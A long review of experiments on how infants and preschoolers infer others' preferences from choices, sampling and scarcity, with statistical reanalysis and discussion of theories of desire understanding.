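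These choices never require a child to act against her own taste. A child who believes that fun toys are better for everyone could think the woman who likes them is a good judge of toys and the woman who likes plastic pipes is a poor one, and so choose the first woman's bag. A child who understood that tastes vary would choose the same bag, because its owner shares her taste. Fawcett and Markson recognise this problem, and their second experiment shows that any such trust is limited to a category. That doesn't rule out the explanation, since a person can be a good judge of food and a poor judge of television. The study shows that two-year-olds can keep track of two people's likings and compare them with their own, but not that they consider a taste for pipes as legitimate as theirs.

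### When projection gives way

Parents report the change at a later age than laboratory experiments do. In *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, Hoicka, Soy-Telli and colleagues (2021) asked parents whether their child understood that other people sometimes have different desires, such as liking broccoli when the child doesn't. From the parents' answers, the researchers estimate that a quarter of children understand this at 22 to 23 months, half at 28 to 29 months and three quarters at 32 to 33 months. They also estimate that half are aware of their own desires at eight to nine months.

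Parents may be slow to notice the ability because they wait for a child to talk about it. In Repacholi and Gopnik's study, about 80% of the 18-month-olds did not yet use a word for wanting, and those who did were no better at the food test. The test is also easier than situations at home, where an adult rarely acts out her disgust at a cracker for ten seconds and then immediately asks for something to eat. A child could pass the test months before she thinks of other people's tastes without help.

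Whether the test uses food or something else also matters. *Toddlers and Preschoolers Understand That Some Preferences Are More Subjective Than Others* (2021) reports experiments with 224 Canadian children aged two and three, who expected other people to share their taste in food more often than their taste in colours. Food may therefore make such a test especially hard, because it is where children most expect agreement. But Repacholi and Gopnik point out that disgust is closely tied to food, which may make an adult's dislike easier to read. They leave open whether 18-month-olds understand desires in general or only tastes in food.

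The experiments fit a gradual change better than a sudden one. Infants of 14 to 17 months mostly offer their own favourite, although about a third don't. At 16 months, the way an adult chose her toys has at most a weak effect on what children offer her, but by about age two, they can set aside their own taste when her choices give them good reason to. The findings at 18 months fall in between and vary too much from study to study to tie the change to a specific age.

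Children do not stop projecting their own taste altogether. Ma and Xu's two-year-olds still gave the adult the interesting toy when her choices revealed nothing about her taste. That guess is sensible because most people probably would prefer that toy, and an adult buying a present for a stranger would reason the same way. During the second year, children change how they respond when the other person's behaviour contradicts the guess.

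## Experiments on whether a preference is one person's or everyone's

A two-year-old who gives an adult the toy she finds boring has set aside her own taste, but she may or may not expect the next visitor to want a boring toy too. To test whether children extend one person's preference to others, experimenters let them watch someone choose a toy and then ask about someone new. A child has reason to expect the new person to want the same toy only if she thinks the preference is shared.

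### One chooser or two

Diesendruck and colleagues extended the toy-box task to test whether children treat a preference as one individual's or as shared. Preschoolers watched one or two demonstrators take only one type of toy, which made up 18%, 50% or 100% of the toys available. The researchers then asked about the demonstrator, a new agent of the same kind and a new agent of a different kind. If the demonstrators were squirrels, for example, the new agents might be another squirrel and a bear.

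| What the children saw | Extended the liking to the same kind of agent | Extended it to a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstrator | No | No |
| Two demonstrators, 50% or 100% box | Yes | No |
| Two demonstrators, 18% box | Yes | Yes |

A lone demonstrator made the selection twice, so children saw it as often as they would have with two demonstrators. The probability of randomly drawing ten targets in a row from the 18% box is about 0.00000004, whether one demonstrator draws all ten or two draw five each (assuming someone refills the box in between). Children who considered only how unlikely the choices were would have treated the two cases alike, but they seem to have cared how many demonstrators made the choices.

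Once an onlooker is sure that the woman likes frogs, seeing her take more of them doesn't help show whether the taste is hers alone or everyone's, because she is equally likely to take them either way. A second woman's choice does help, because the two hypotheses predict different things about her. On the invented figures used earlier (a probability of 0.9 if frogs are generically desirable and 0.5 if tastes split evenly), seeing her take frogs favours generic desirability by 1.8 to one. An onlooker who had thought the hypotheses equally likely should now give generic desirability a probability of about 0.64.

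That is a modest shift, and preschoolers seem to assume at first that likings are personal. An onlooker who began at four to one in favour of individual preference would still favour it by about 2.2 to one. One extra chooser would change her mind only if she found the agreement more surprising, for example because she thought tastes varied so much that only one stranger in ten would share the first woman's favourite. The second woman's choice would then be nine-to-one evidence for generic desirability.

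As before, the second woman's choice is informative only if she had an alternative to frogs. Yet Diesendruck and colleagues report that children extended the choice of two demonstrators to others of the same kind, and do not limit this finding to the boxes that offered a choice. If the finding also holds for the 100% box, the children may have learned a custom ("this is what squirrels play with") without learning anything about what squirrels like.

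The result for a different kind of agent is also puzzling. Two squirrels choosing discs can't show whether only squirrels like discs or everyone does, just as one squirrel can't show whether only he likes them or all squirrels do. The children would need to see what another kind of animal, such as a bear, chooses. Yet those who saw the 18% box still expected a different kind of agent to like discs. They may have thought that going out of one's way for a scarce toy shows a strong liking, and that two individuals liking a toy that much suggests the toy is good. Or the scarce toys may just have looked special.

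Another experiment suggests that older children care more about whether several people do something or one person repeats it. In *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, children saw either a group of Smurfs perform the same dance or one Smurf repeat it. They could then learn a word for an unfamiliar object from a Smurf who did a new dance. Of the children who saw the group, 49 of 81 (60%) adopted this Smurf's word, compared with 39 of 89 (44%) of those who saw the repeated dance. There was almost no gap among two- to three-year-olds, but it grew to 58% versus 41% among four- to five-year-olds and 81% versus 29% among five- to six-year-olds.

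Surprisingly, the older children learned more from a Smurf who had departed from the group's dance. They clearly distinguished a group from one individual acting repeatedly, but did not treat agreement as a reason to follow the majority. The youngest children showed no such effect, but this is only a mild reason to doubt that preschoolers consider how many people make a choice, because choosing whom to learn a word from differs greatly from predicting what someone likes.

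### When an adult addresses the child

A single adult may be able to signal that a thing is good for everyone. In *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, 18-month-olds expected other people to share an adult's attitude to an object only if the adult had first addressed the infants.

The study tests a prediction of natural pedagogy, a theory that its co-author György Gergely developed with Gergely Csibra. As Heyes (2016) describes it in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, the theory is that infants genetically inherit tendencies that make them receptive to teaching. The signals that prepare an infant to be taught include eye contact, the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies, and responding in turn to what the infant does. An infant who picks up these signals should expect to learn something generally true about an object. The infant should then take an adult's delighted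 face to mean that the object is nice, whereas the same face glimpsed from the side would mean that the adult likes it.

A simpler explanation is that eye contact and baby talk make infants pay attention. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze in attention-grabbing situations, whether or not the adult used communicative signals. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one later conceptual replication of this result.

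Attention alone doesn't easily explain what the 18-month-olds did. The infants whom nobody addressed still attributed the attitude to the adult who showed the emotion. If they had just watched less closely, they should have learned less about everyone, including her. But attention could still explain the result if the two groups attended to different things. An adult who catches an infant's eye and then turns to an object may draw the infant's attention to the object, whereas an adult who reacts by herself may draw it to her own face. One infant would then remember a nice object and the other a pleased woman, even if neither understood anything about communication.

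The infants' own tastes might also have changed. An infant who sees a display of delight directed at her may come to like the object herself and then assume that other people share her taste, as the infants who offered crackers did. Researchers could check this by letting infants choose an object for themselves before asking about anyone else.

Heyes objects to the theory's account of where the sensitivity comes from. Young gibbons and rhesus monkeys also prefer eye contact, and newly hatched bobwhite chicks are more likely to approach a maternal call if they have previously heard it in response to their own distress calls. Heyes concludes that these tendencies evolved for social bonding and general learning, and that children become good pupils through experience. This is compatible with the emotion study's result, because by 18 months an infant has had many chances to learn that when adults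 look at her and talk about something, what they convey is usually true of the thing.

Later experiments have weakened other evidence for natural pedagogy. Silverstein, Parise and Westermann (2020), in *Evaluating the replicability and specificity of evidence for natural pedagogy theory*, describe two failed attempts to replicate an experiment on infants' memory, the only study they considered hard to explain by simpler mechanisms. FORRT's *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants* describes the statistical support for no effect as moderate. In a further study, Silverstein and colleagues expected infants to be more likely to pass on actions that an adult had demonstrated for them, but the infants favoured simple actions. None of these experiments repeated the emotion study, but they make its explanation less secure and give a reason to replicate it.

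An experiment with younger infants is harder to reconcile with the theory. Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, showed 30 infants of about 13 months an actor who looked them in the eye, greeted them, smiled at an object and said "I like this" in Mandarin. Although the actor had addressed them, the infants expected only that actor, not a new one, to keep preferring the same kind of object. Perhaps "I like this" marked the taste as personal, if 13-month-olds understand the words, or perhaps infants learn to extend a preference to other people a few months later. But *Vicarious representation* describes an experiment in which even 10-month-olds, after seeing one agent repeatedly choose a yellow cube over a green pyramid, expected a second agent to choose the cube too. Age alone therefore can't explain when infants extend a choice to others.

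### Predicting one person's taste from a team

Members of a group can also share a preference. If four members of a family eat olives, there is some reason to offer olives to the fifth, even if most people dislike them. In *Preschoolers use minimal statistical information about social groups to infer the preferences*, Vélez and Gweon (2020) asked how children use this kind of evidence when they have very little of it.

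The study tested 97 four- and five-year-olds and 262 adults. Each child watched cartoon creatures called Gazorps, four in red and four in blue, walk up one by one to two baskets of invented fruit and take their favourite. Some children then saw a new Gazorp in a team's uniform, and the experimenter asked which fruit it liked. Others saw a Gazorp that had lost its shirt but was carrying its favourite fruit, and had to say which team it belonged to.

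Vélez and Gweon compared the answers with a Bayesian model that treats each team separately. The model begins by considering every possible split of tastes within a team equally likely. If *k* of the *n* members it has seen took a given fruit, the probability that the next member likes that fruit is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula gives 5/6, or 0.83, after four out of four and 0.5 after two out of four. It doesn't use the other team's choices. The table shows how many participants expected the newcomer to like the fruit its team had favoured or, if the team was mixed, the fruit that only its team had chosen.

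| Newcomer's team | Other team | Model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chose one fruit | All chose the other fruit | 0.83 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| All chose one fruit | Mixed | 0.83 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Mixed | All chose one fruit | 0.50 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The adults' answers were close to the model's. The children's answers differed from the model's in the second row, where they were no better than chance at predicting the taste of a newcomer whose team-mates all agreed. Vélez and Gweon suggest that the mixed team had taught the children that tastes vary within teams, which made them less confident about the unanimous team.

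They also describe this as pooling evidence across the groups, but the children can't have simply pooled it. In the first row, the eight Gazorps split evenly between the fruits, so a child who lumped them together would have had to guess, and 15 of 17 children did not. The children must have used the other team to judge how much members of any team tend to agree. Two unanimous teams suggest that team-mates share tastes, and a mixed team suggests that they often don't.

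The evidence for this explanation is thin. The difference between 15 of 17 and 8 of 15 is borderline (an exact test gives p of about .05). In a second experiment, Vélez and Gweon shrank the mixed team from four members to two, which should have given children less reason for doubt. In preliminary results, 24 of 32 children expected the newcomer to share its team's taste. (The paper prints 30 of 32, but the confidence interval and p-value beside it fit 24.) The rise from 53% to 75% is only about one and a half times its standard error.

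The children did well on the opposite task, naming the matching team 42 times out of 49 across the three arrangements. Preschoolers in earlier studies had readily predicted a property from a group but not the group from the property. Vélez and Gweon argue that inferring the group makes sense only when the groups differ, because if everyone likes olives, you can't tell which family someone belongs to from the fact that they like olives.

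Their paper also summarises the experiment by Diesendruck and colleagues as showing that children who see two people make an unlikely choice extend the preference only within the group. That holds for the 50% and 100% boxes, but after the 18% box, where the choice was least likely to be due to chance, children extended the preference to people outside the team.

### Half-empty boxes

In the toy-box task, the discs were scarce before Squirrel arrived, which made his choice of them informative. On a shop shelf, a product may instead be scarce because many customers have already chosen it. Shoppers rarely see those choices, but they do see what is left. *Children's understanding of economic demand* (Smith-Flores, Applin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four- to ten-year-olds understand this kind of scarcity and whether they act on it.

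In the first experiment, 36 children saw pairs of boxes holding two different kinds of sticker, all face down. One box had two stickers left and the other had eight. The experimenter explained that both boxes used to be full, and that other children had seen the stickers and bought some. Each child then bought a sticker with a token, and then said which box the others had liked more.

The empty compartments represent many children's choices. In one pair of boxes, seven of the eight missing stickers were of the scarcer kind. On the earlier figures, that favours generic desirability over evenly split tastes by about 12 to one. In the other pair, ten of the 14 missing stickers were of the scarcer kind. More children had chosen, but four choosing the more common kind is more than one would expect if nine in ten preferred the scarcer kind, so this pair slightly favours an even split. Smith-Flores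 and colleagues found no difference in how children responded to the two pairs.

By about age six, children across the experiments consistently said that the others had preferred the scarcer stickers, but they rarely bought those stickers themselves. The statistical model for the first experiment gives a five-year-old a 0.96 probability of naming the scarcer box as the others' favourite but only a 0.16 probability of buying from it.

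When the experimenter showed another 36 children the same boxes without mentioning earlier buyers, they guessed at chance about what others would prefer, so the earlier children weren't just attracted to scarcity or assuming that others were. This also makes it less likely that preschoolers in the toy-box task picked the rare toy because rare things look special. Smith-Flores and colleagues cite work in which four- and five-year-olds in Israel and Taiwan took the more abundant prize for themselves.

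The researchers tried several explanations for why children ignored the crowd when they chose for themselves.

- The children might not have cared enough about a free sticker. But when they had to trade a sticker of their own, they favoured the popular kind reliably only at about age ten.
- They might have been too excited to think. But when they predicted what another child would take, they did not reliably pick the popular kind until about eight.
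- They might have doubted the other children's taste. But it made little difference whether they had learned that the others preferred shiny stars to plain white circles or the reverse.

A liking for full boxes probably explains part of the gap, especially among the younger children, but it can't explain all of it. At the start of the last of these experiments, the boxes were equally full and the experimenter said which one the other children thought had better stickers. Only 37 of 72 children chose from that box.

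Children might accept that others liked a sticker without thinking that they would like it themselves. That would fit their reluctance to predict another child's choice from the sticker's popularity, and it would mean that they treat popularity as a collection of individual preferences. This fits less well with Fawcett and Markson's study, in which most of the two-year-olds took the favourite toy of a woman who shared their taste. However, those children had seen her agree with them about four pairs of toys, while the sticker buyers were strangers whose taste the child had seen at most once.

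Adults behaved differently, but they also made the distinction. Of 61 adults who did an online version with flower seeds, 40 chose the scarcer packets both times. Adults named the scarcer kind as other people's favourite on 94% of trials and chose it for themselves on 71%. Five of those who chose the less popular kind said they wanted something unusual in their garden, so people may correctly work out what is popular and still have a good reason not to choose it.

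### How the cues compare

Seeing what other people choose gives the most direct evidence of how widely a preference is shared. A half-empty box of stickers is weaker evidence, because the onlooker can't tell whether later buyers picked the sticker for its design or because the box was already emptying.

When an adult addresses a child, the child doesn't need to find a second chooser to judge whether a preference is shared, but has to rely on the adult. Someone who looks a child in the eye and praises olives may be describing only her own taste. Wording may guide children in a similar way. In the experiments by Flanagan and colleagues, whether the experimenter had described an agent's actions as being about preferences or about something else, such as labels, changed how much it mattered that the actions looked non-random.

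Children use an adult's direct address as a cue at 18 months, the number of choosers in the preschool years, and a depleted supply at about six. This order makes sense because the child has to work out more each time. An adult who addresses her shows the attitude openly. With two demonstrators, she has to compare their choices, and with a half-empty box, she has to imagine the choosers as well. But the tasks differ in so many other ways that the order could be due to the methods used.

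One experiment could compare two of the cues by varying whether one or two demonstrators choose from the 18% box, and whether they address the child first or ignore her. If being addressed makes children treat a preference as a fact about the toy, they should expect a newcomer to share it after seeing one demonstrator, and a second should add little. If being addressed only makes children watch more closely, they should still treat one demonstrator's preference as personal, and expect a newcomer to share it only after seeing a second.

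## Looking-time and pupil studies with infants and young children

To infer a preference when someone takes five toys of a rare kind from a box, a child must be able to expect blind draws to roughly match the mix in the box, and to drop that expectation when the person can see the toys and has a favourite. Toddlers can show what they think by handing over a toy, but younger infants often can't, so psychologists usually look for these abilities by measuring how long infants look at what happens.

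### What longer looking can show

*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to a 1985 experiment with 5.5-month-olds. The infants watched a screen swing through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. An experimenter then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen still swung all the way, as though the box had vanished, than when it stopped at the box. A preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the shorter swing, since they had already grown bored with the full one. The difference disappeared when the box was out of the screen's way.

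Longer looking by itself shows only that infants can tell two events apart and that one holds their attention more. To conclude that an event violated the infants' expectations, researchers have to rule out simpler reasons for the longer looking, such as an unfamiliar colour or movement. Margoni and colleagues, who defend the method, agree that every study needs such controls.

Paulus (2022) argues in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that psychologists should give up the method. Infants sometimes prefer what is new and sometimes what is familiar, and researchers often can't predict which. A busy scene also has too many features for anyone to control them all. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply that other measures of behaviour and brain activity support the usual interpretation. Infants who have just seen something unexpected, for example, are more likely to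 explore and learn about it. This evidence is a good reason to trust the method in general, but it can't show whether the infants in a particular experiment were responding to a probability or to a colour.

### Blind draws and deliberate ones

Xu and Garcia (2008) tested whether 8-month-olds expect a random sample to resemble its source. According to *Expecting the Unexpected* (Wu, Merrick and Gweon, 2024), an experimenter drew five balls at random from a box of red and white balls. Infants looked longer at a sample of one red and four white balls if the box was mostly red than if it was mostly white. Because the sample was the same in both cases, its colours alone can't explain the difference. If 80% of the balls are red, a random draw of five would give one red and four white about 0.6% of the time, and four red and one white about 41% of the time.

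An infant could still respond this way without any idea of chance, by noticing that a mostly white row of balls looks different from a mostly red box. Xu and Denison (2009) provided evidence against this explanation by changing what 11-month-olds knew about the person drawing the balls. According to Gweon's *Learning in the Social Context* (2012), infants expected a random sample to match the box, but not when the experimenter had shown that she preferred certain balls and then picked them deliberately. Infants who only compared colours should have reacted to the mismatch in both cases.

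Love reports in *Your Baby Is a Statistician* that when the experimenter was blindfolded, the infants ignored her preference and again seemed surprised when the box turned out to be an unlikely source of the sample. They apparently understood that a person needs to see the balls to pick the ones she prefers. But they had learned the experimenter's preference beforehand and only had to apply it, whereas a child watching Squirrel has to work out the preference from the sample.

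### Which balls squeak

Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) studied how infants, 15 months old on average, generalize from a sample. They measured what the infants did instead of how long they looked. An experimenter took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which made no sound when squeezed. Infants who thought all the balls squeaked should have tried squeezing the yellow ball.

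When blue balls are rare, taking three in a row suggests that the experimenter is choosing them, perhaps because only the blue ones squeak. Gweon and her co-authors expressed this reasoning as a ratio, L, which compares the probability of the sample if all the balls squeak with its probability if only the blue ones do:

L = β^n / (α + (1 − α)β^n)

Here β is the share of blue balls in the box, *n* is the number she takes, and α is the prior probability that she picks only from the balls that squeak. If all the balls squeak, the probability that she takes only blue ones is β^n, whether she draws at random from the box or picks from the squeaky balls. If only the blue balls squeak, that probability is 1 when she picks from the squeaky balls and β^n when she draws at random from the box. A lower L therefore means stronger evidence that yellow balls don't squeak.

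The table uses α = 0.5, except where the experimenter's behaviour showed how she was sampling. The counts follow from the percentages Gweon reports.

| What the experimenter did | Blue balls in the box | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took three blue balls | 75% | 0.59 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Peered in and picked three blue balls | 75% | 0.42 | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Took one blue ball | 25% | 0.40 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
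| Took one blue ball and squeezed it six times | 25% | 0.40 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Took two blue balls | 25% | 0.12 | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Took three blue balls | 25% | 0.03 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Took three blue balls (repeated with new infants) | 25% | 0.03 | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Shook three blue balls out of the box | 25% | 1.00 | 13 of 17 (76%) |

The last row is the most informative. The infants saw the same three blue balls come from the same mostly yellow box, but the experimenter had shaken them out and so could not have chosen them. Most infants then squeezed the yellow ball. A mismatch between the sample and the box therefore can't explain why so few squeezed it when she had reached in and taken the blue balls. Paulus's objections to looking time don't apply here because the researchers counted squeezes.

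Gweon could not tell whether infants work out how an adult is choosing or assume that adults choose selectively unless they see otherwise. Both versions of the model fit the results well. In the toy-box task, however, children who always assumed selective choice would infer a preference from common toys as well as rare ones, and the 20-month-olds did not.

These infants drew a conclusion about the balls but may not have inferred anything about the experimenter's taste. She could have taken blue balls because they squeak, without particularly liking them.

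### Expecting the same colour again

Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues (2016), in *Infants Use Statistical Sampling to Understand the Psychological World*, tested 10-month-olds on a task much closer to the preference inference. As Kayhan, Heil and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information*, an actor repeatedly took balls of one colour from a box while the infants became used to the event. She then took a ball of either the same colour or the other one. Infants who had seen her take the rare colour looked longer when she switched, while those who had seen her take the common colour looked about equally long either way.

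Infants in the rare-colour group saw her switch to the common colour, which a blind draw would usually produce. If they had expected her to draw blind, they should have looked longer when she took another rare ball. Instead, they seem to have expected her to keep choosing the rare colour.

A difference in attention could also explain the result. If the run of rare balls was more interesting, infants may have watched it more closely and remembered its colour better, so a change of colour stood out more. It is also odd that the other group did not react when the actor switched from the common colour to the rare one, because that ball was both a change and an unlikely draw. Perhaps one rare ball after many common ones isn't surprising enough to make infants look longer.

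Even if the infants expected the actor to keep choosing the rare colour, they may not have thought that she in particular liked it. Wellman and colleagues conclude cautiously that infants "plausibly infer underlying causal mechanisms" from such events.

### Following a puppet ball by ball

Infants may look at an event for many seconds, so looking time combines their first reaction with whatever they work out afterwards. Pupils widen faster, which let Kayhan and colleagues follow how children's expectations changed from one ball to the next as the children watched films of a hand puppet taking five balls from a box. The box held four yellow balls for every green one. The puppet ducked out of sight to pick each ball, so its movements didn't show whether it was choosing.

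Some children saw four green balls and then a yellow one, and others saw four yellow balls and then a green one. The researchers compared three accounts of how children might predict the fifth ball.

- Children who attend only to the previous balls should be equally surprised by a change of colour in either film.
- Children who also consider the mix in the box should be more surprised by a change to green, which is rare.
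- Children who conclude that the puppet is picking out green balls should be more surprised by a change to yellow, even though yellow is common.

The table shows how much 24-month-olds' pupils widened on average compared with the start of the film. Kayhan and colleagues analysed the first two balls and the last two.

| What the puppet took | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 4 | Ball 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
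| Four green, then yellow | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Four yellow, then green | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The rare green balls produced larger responses at first. By the fourth ball the two groups no longer differed reliably, as expected if the children had got used to the puppet taking green. The change to yellow then produced a larger increase than the change to green, which only the third account predicts. The small response to the green ball makes sense because four yellow balls and one green exactly match the mix in the box.

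Brightness also affects pupils, and green was the rare colour in every film, but if green balls had widened the children's pupils simply by being darker, the fifth ball should have produced the opposite result. A more serious concern is that the group that saw green first had wider pupils at all four points in the table, and some of those children may just have been more alert. The best evidence that the children revised their expectations is therefore the change from the fourth ball to the fifth, but the two groups' changes differ with only modest significance (p = .04, with about 20 children in each group).

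Kayhan and colleagues say the children attributed a "picking bias" to the puppet. They point out that the puppet might have liked green or might have had the task of collecting green balls. Pupil responses can't show which reason the children had in mind, if any.

The 18-month-olds' pupils did not change reliably from the start of the film, so the researchers drew no conclusion about that age. This may be because younger children don't think of puppets as making choices. Kayhan and colleagues cite evidence that infants who see a non-random sample expect a person, not a mechanical claw, to have drawn it. Pupil size may also be a poor measure at younger ages. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports that the pupils of nine- to ten-month-olds did not clearly respond to unexpected events in general.

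### Do infants expect random samples to match the box?

Infants do not always look longer at improbable draws. *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events* (Yeung, Denison and Johnson, 2016) describes earlier experiments in which 12-month-olds responded to the probability of a single draw when a box held three objects of one kind and one of another, but not when it held 12 and four. The ratio was the same, but the larger set had too many objects for an infant to track individually.

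In one experiment, 19 infants aged about eight to 11 months saw a woman draw a ball from a container in which none, half or all of the balls were the colour of the one she drew. The infants looked at the whole scene for about as long after an impossible draw as after a certain one. But eye tracking showed that after the impossible draw they looked more at the ball and its container than at the other containers. Total looking time can therefore miss a reaction even to an impossible event, so finding no difference in it is weak evidence that infants have no expectation.

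Wu and colleagues later ran two larger, preregistered experiments, each with 64 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter appeared to draw one ball from a box in which 95% of the balls were the same colour, and peeked at it before showing the infant. She looked surprised on the first two trials and unsurprised on the last two, or the reverse. Infants who first saw her unsurprised looked longer at a rare ball than at a common one, by a little over half a standard deviation on the first trial.

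When the surprised trials came first, the usual effect did not appear even on the later trials where she showed no surprise. Wu and colleagues suspect that her surprise was striking enough to disrupt the later trials. Even when the unsurprised trials came first, the difference across those two trials was only about 0.39 standard deviations. An experiment in which 28 infants each saw both outcomes would miss an effect of that size about half the time. Infants probably expect the common colour, but small studies will often give conflicting results.

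The strongest challenge comes from a task in which children choose for themselves. In an earlier study by Denison and Xu, 12-month-olds picked between two hidden lollipops, each drawn blind from a different jar, and usually chose the one from the jar with a higher proportion of their favourite kind. Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy (*Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, 2020) point out that the parents held their children and could see the jars, so they may have unintentionally influenced the choice. In their own version, the parents wore opaque glasses.

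Children first learned that blue plastic eggs contained a finger puppet and white ones were empty. The experimenter then drew one egg from each of two boxes without looking and hid each egg in a separate cup. One box held 9 blue eggs and 3 white ones. The other held 16 blue and 48 white, so it had more blue eggs but a much lower proportion of them. In a control condition, one box held only blue eggs and the other only white ones.

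| Children who chose the cup from the better box | 12-month-olds | Three- and four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with different proportions of blue eggs | 17 of 34 (50%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |
| One box all blue, the other all white | 18 of 31 (58%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |

The infants' results are weak evidence about their grasp of proportions, because the infants also failed when the outcome was certain. They may not have wanted the blue eggs. When Placì and colleagues tested preferences beforehand, 28 of 62 infants chose the empty egg. The researchers excluded those infants, but if the others had also chosen at random, the remaining group would still have had no preference for blue.

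The older children's failure is harder to dismiss. If they had judged proportions as well as they judged certain outcomes, only about 2% of such groups would have scored 18 or lower. Some may have suspected the experimenter of a trick, since almost a third chose wrongly even in the control condition. But Placì and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a machine did the drawing. About 90% of the children in that study chose correctly when the outcome was certain, but they were still at chance when they had to use proportions.

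Placì and colleagues find it hard to believe that infants can do what preschoolers can't. The review *Infant Statisticians* concludes that the evidence favours real probabilistic inference in infancy over simple rules of thumb. *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* suggests that infants might do better than older people partly because infants experience the statistics directly, while older people often get a description. This difference doesn't explain the egg results well, because the preschoolers also saw the boxes and watched the draws.

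### Counting toys instead of judging proportions

The egg experiment doesn't show that preschoolers fail to expect mostly common toys from a blind draw. Its children had to compare two boxes, predict a hidden egg from each and choose the better cup, whereas a child watching Squirrel sees one box and only has to notice that he took what was scarce. If preschoolers did lack this expectation, they would have no reason to find five rare toys surprising, and psychologists would need another explanation for the toy-box results, such as the attraction of rare things.

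A child may not need proportions to infer Squirrel's preference. The 18% box also held fewer discs than other toys, so she could reason that Squirrel took discs even though there were not many. In Placì and colleagues' test, this kind of shortcut failed because the worse box held more blue eggs. Preschoolers could therefore fail that test and still infer preferences from a toy box.

A child who only checks whether the targets are the smaller group should infer a preference most strongly from the 18% box, but the inference should not weaken steadily from 18% to 50% to 100%. This pattern fits the follow-up by Diesendruck and colleagues better than the original experiment by Kushnir and colleagues. Researchers could test for this shortcut by having someone take three targets from a box in which targets make up either 40% or 10% of the toys. Targets are the smaller group in both boxes, but someone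 drawing three toys blindly would get all targets about 6% of the time from the first box and 0.1% from the second. Only children who consider how rare the targets are should be more confident that the person prefers them when they come from the 10% box.

Later behaviour may also change what people conclude from a sample. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025), an animated agent took four objects of the rarer kind from a box containing seven of that kind and 31 of the common kind. In one condition it then moved towards an object of the common kind, contradicting the preference suggested by its choices. The study reports that children and adults can set aside basic principles after seeing a little such counterevidence on screen. If this also applies to sampling, people readily revise a preference they have inferred from a handful of rare toys.

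## Do toddlers understand subjective desire, or only what is good for whom?

Psychologists have long disagreed about what toddlers understand when they hand an adult some broccoli. They may understand that the adult wants it. Wanting something means having a point of view about it, and two people can take opposite views of the same outcome. Or toddlers may have a simpler idea, that broccoli is good for that adult to have, much as water is good for plants.

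### Explaining actions by good reasons

Josef Perner, a psychologist, and Johannes Roessler, a philosopher, argue that young children explain what people do by the facts that make it worth doing. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) set out this teleological account in *The practical other*. Suppose a hungry woman walks to a cafeteria. An adult might say that she wants food and believes the cafeteria has some. On the teleological account, a young child reasons that eating would be good for the woman and that the cafeteria has food, so she has a good reason to go there. The child can consider the woman's hunger, but only as a fact that makes eating good for her.

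This way of thinking fails when someone is mistaken. In the standard false-belief test, a boy called Max puts his chocolate somewhere, and someone moves it while he is away. Children under about four usually say he will look in the new place, which is where he has good reason to go. Older children say he will look where he left it. Perner and colleagues suggest that the older children can suppose the chocolate is still where Max left it and work out that he would then have good reason to go there.

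They think the same advance lets children see that people can differ about what is good. If so, children should begin to understand desires as points of view at about the age they pass the false-belief test.

### Broccoli for adults, crackers for children

A child could pass Repacholi and Gopnik's food test by treating broccoli as good for adults and crackers as good for children. Schünemann and colleagues compare this to rotten meat, which is good for hyenas but not for people. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *"This way!", "No! That way!"*, note that the test involves two different eaters. "It is good that she eats broccoli" and "it is good that I eat crackers" are about different events, so a child can accept both.

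The same reasoning extends to the toddlers in Ma and Xu's study who gave an adult a boring toy. An adult who looks into a jar of mostly interesting toys and takes out six boring ones presumably has a good reason, so it must be good for her to have boring toys. On the teleological account, what is good for one person gives other people a reason to help, so the child also has a reason to hand her one. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, point out that children become good at helping, informing and comforting others during their second year. If the jar held only boring toys, the adult could not have taken anything else. The child then has no reason to think that boring toys are good for her, and offers the interesting one.

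As with the frogs, changing the mix in the jar could not distinguish "boring toys are good for her" from "she likes boring toys".

If "good for her" means "good for adults", the teleological account has difficulty explaining two findings. Fawcett and Markson's two-year-olds kept track of two women with opposite tastes, and Diesendruck's preschoolers did not expect a second squirrel to share the first one's liking. A teleologist can reply that plain toys are good for one particular woman because they make her happy, but this leaves little difference between what is good for her and what she likes. The remaining difference is that a child who thinks only about what is good for whom can't make sense of a single event that is good from one person's point of view and bad from another's.

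### Why desire might come first

The more common view is that children understand desires as points of view well before they understand beliefs that way. *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning* (Steglich-Petersen and Michael, 2015) cites an experiment in which two-year-olds thought about a character whose desire or belief differed from their own. When the desire differed, 85% of the children answered correctly on all three trials, compared with 45% when the belief differed. A teleologist can reply that the children only needed to know which object would be good for the character to find.

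One argument for the common view is that everyday explanations mention desires more often than beliefs. People say "she went to the shop because she wanted milk" without adding that she believed the shop sold it. Rakoczy and colleagues argue that children therefore hear more about desires. Children's own quarrels are also usually about what to do, not what is true.

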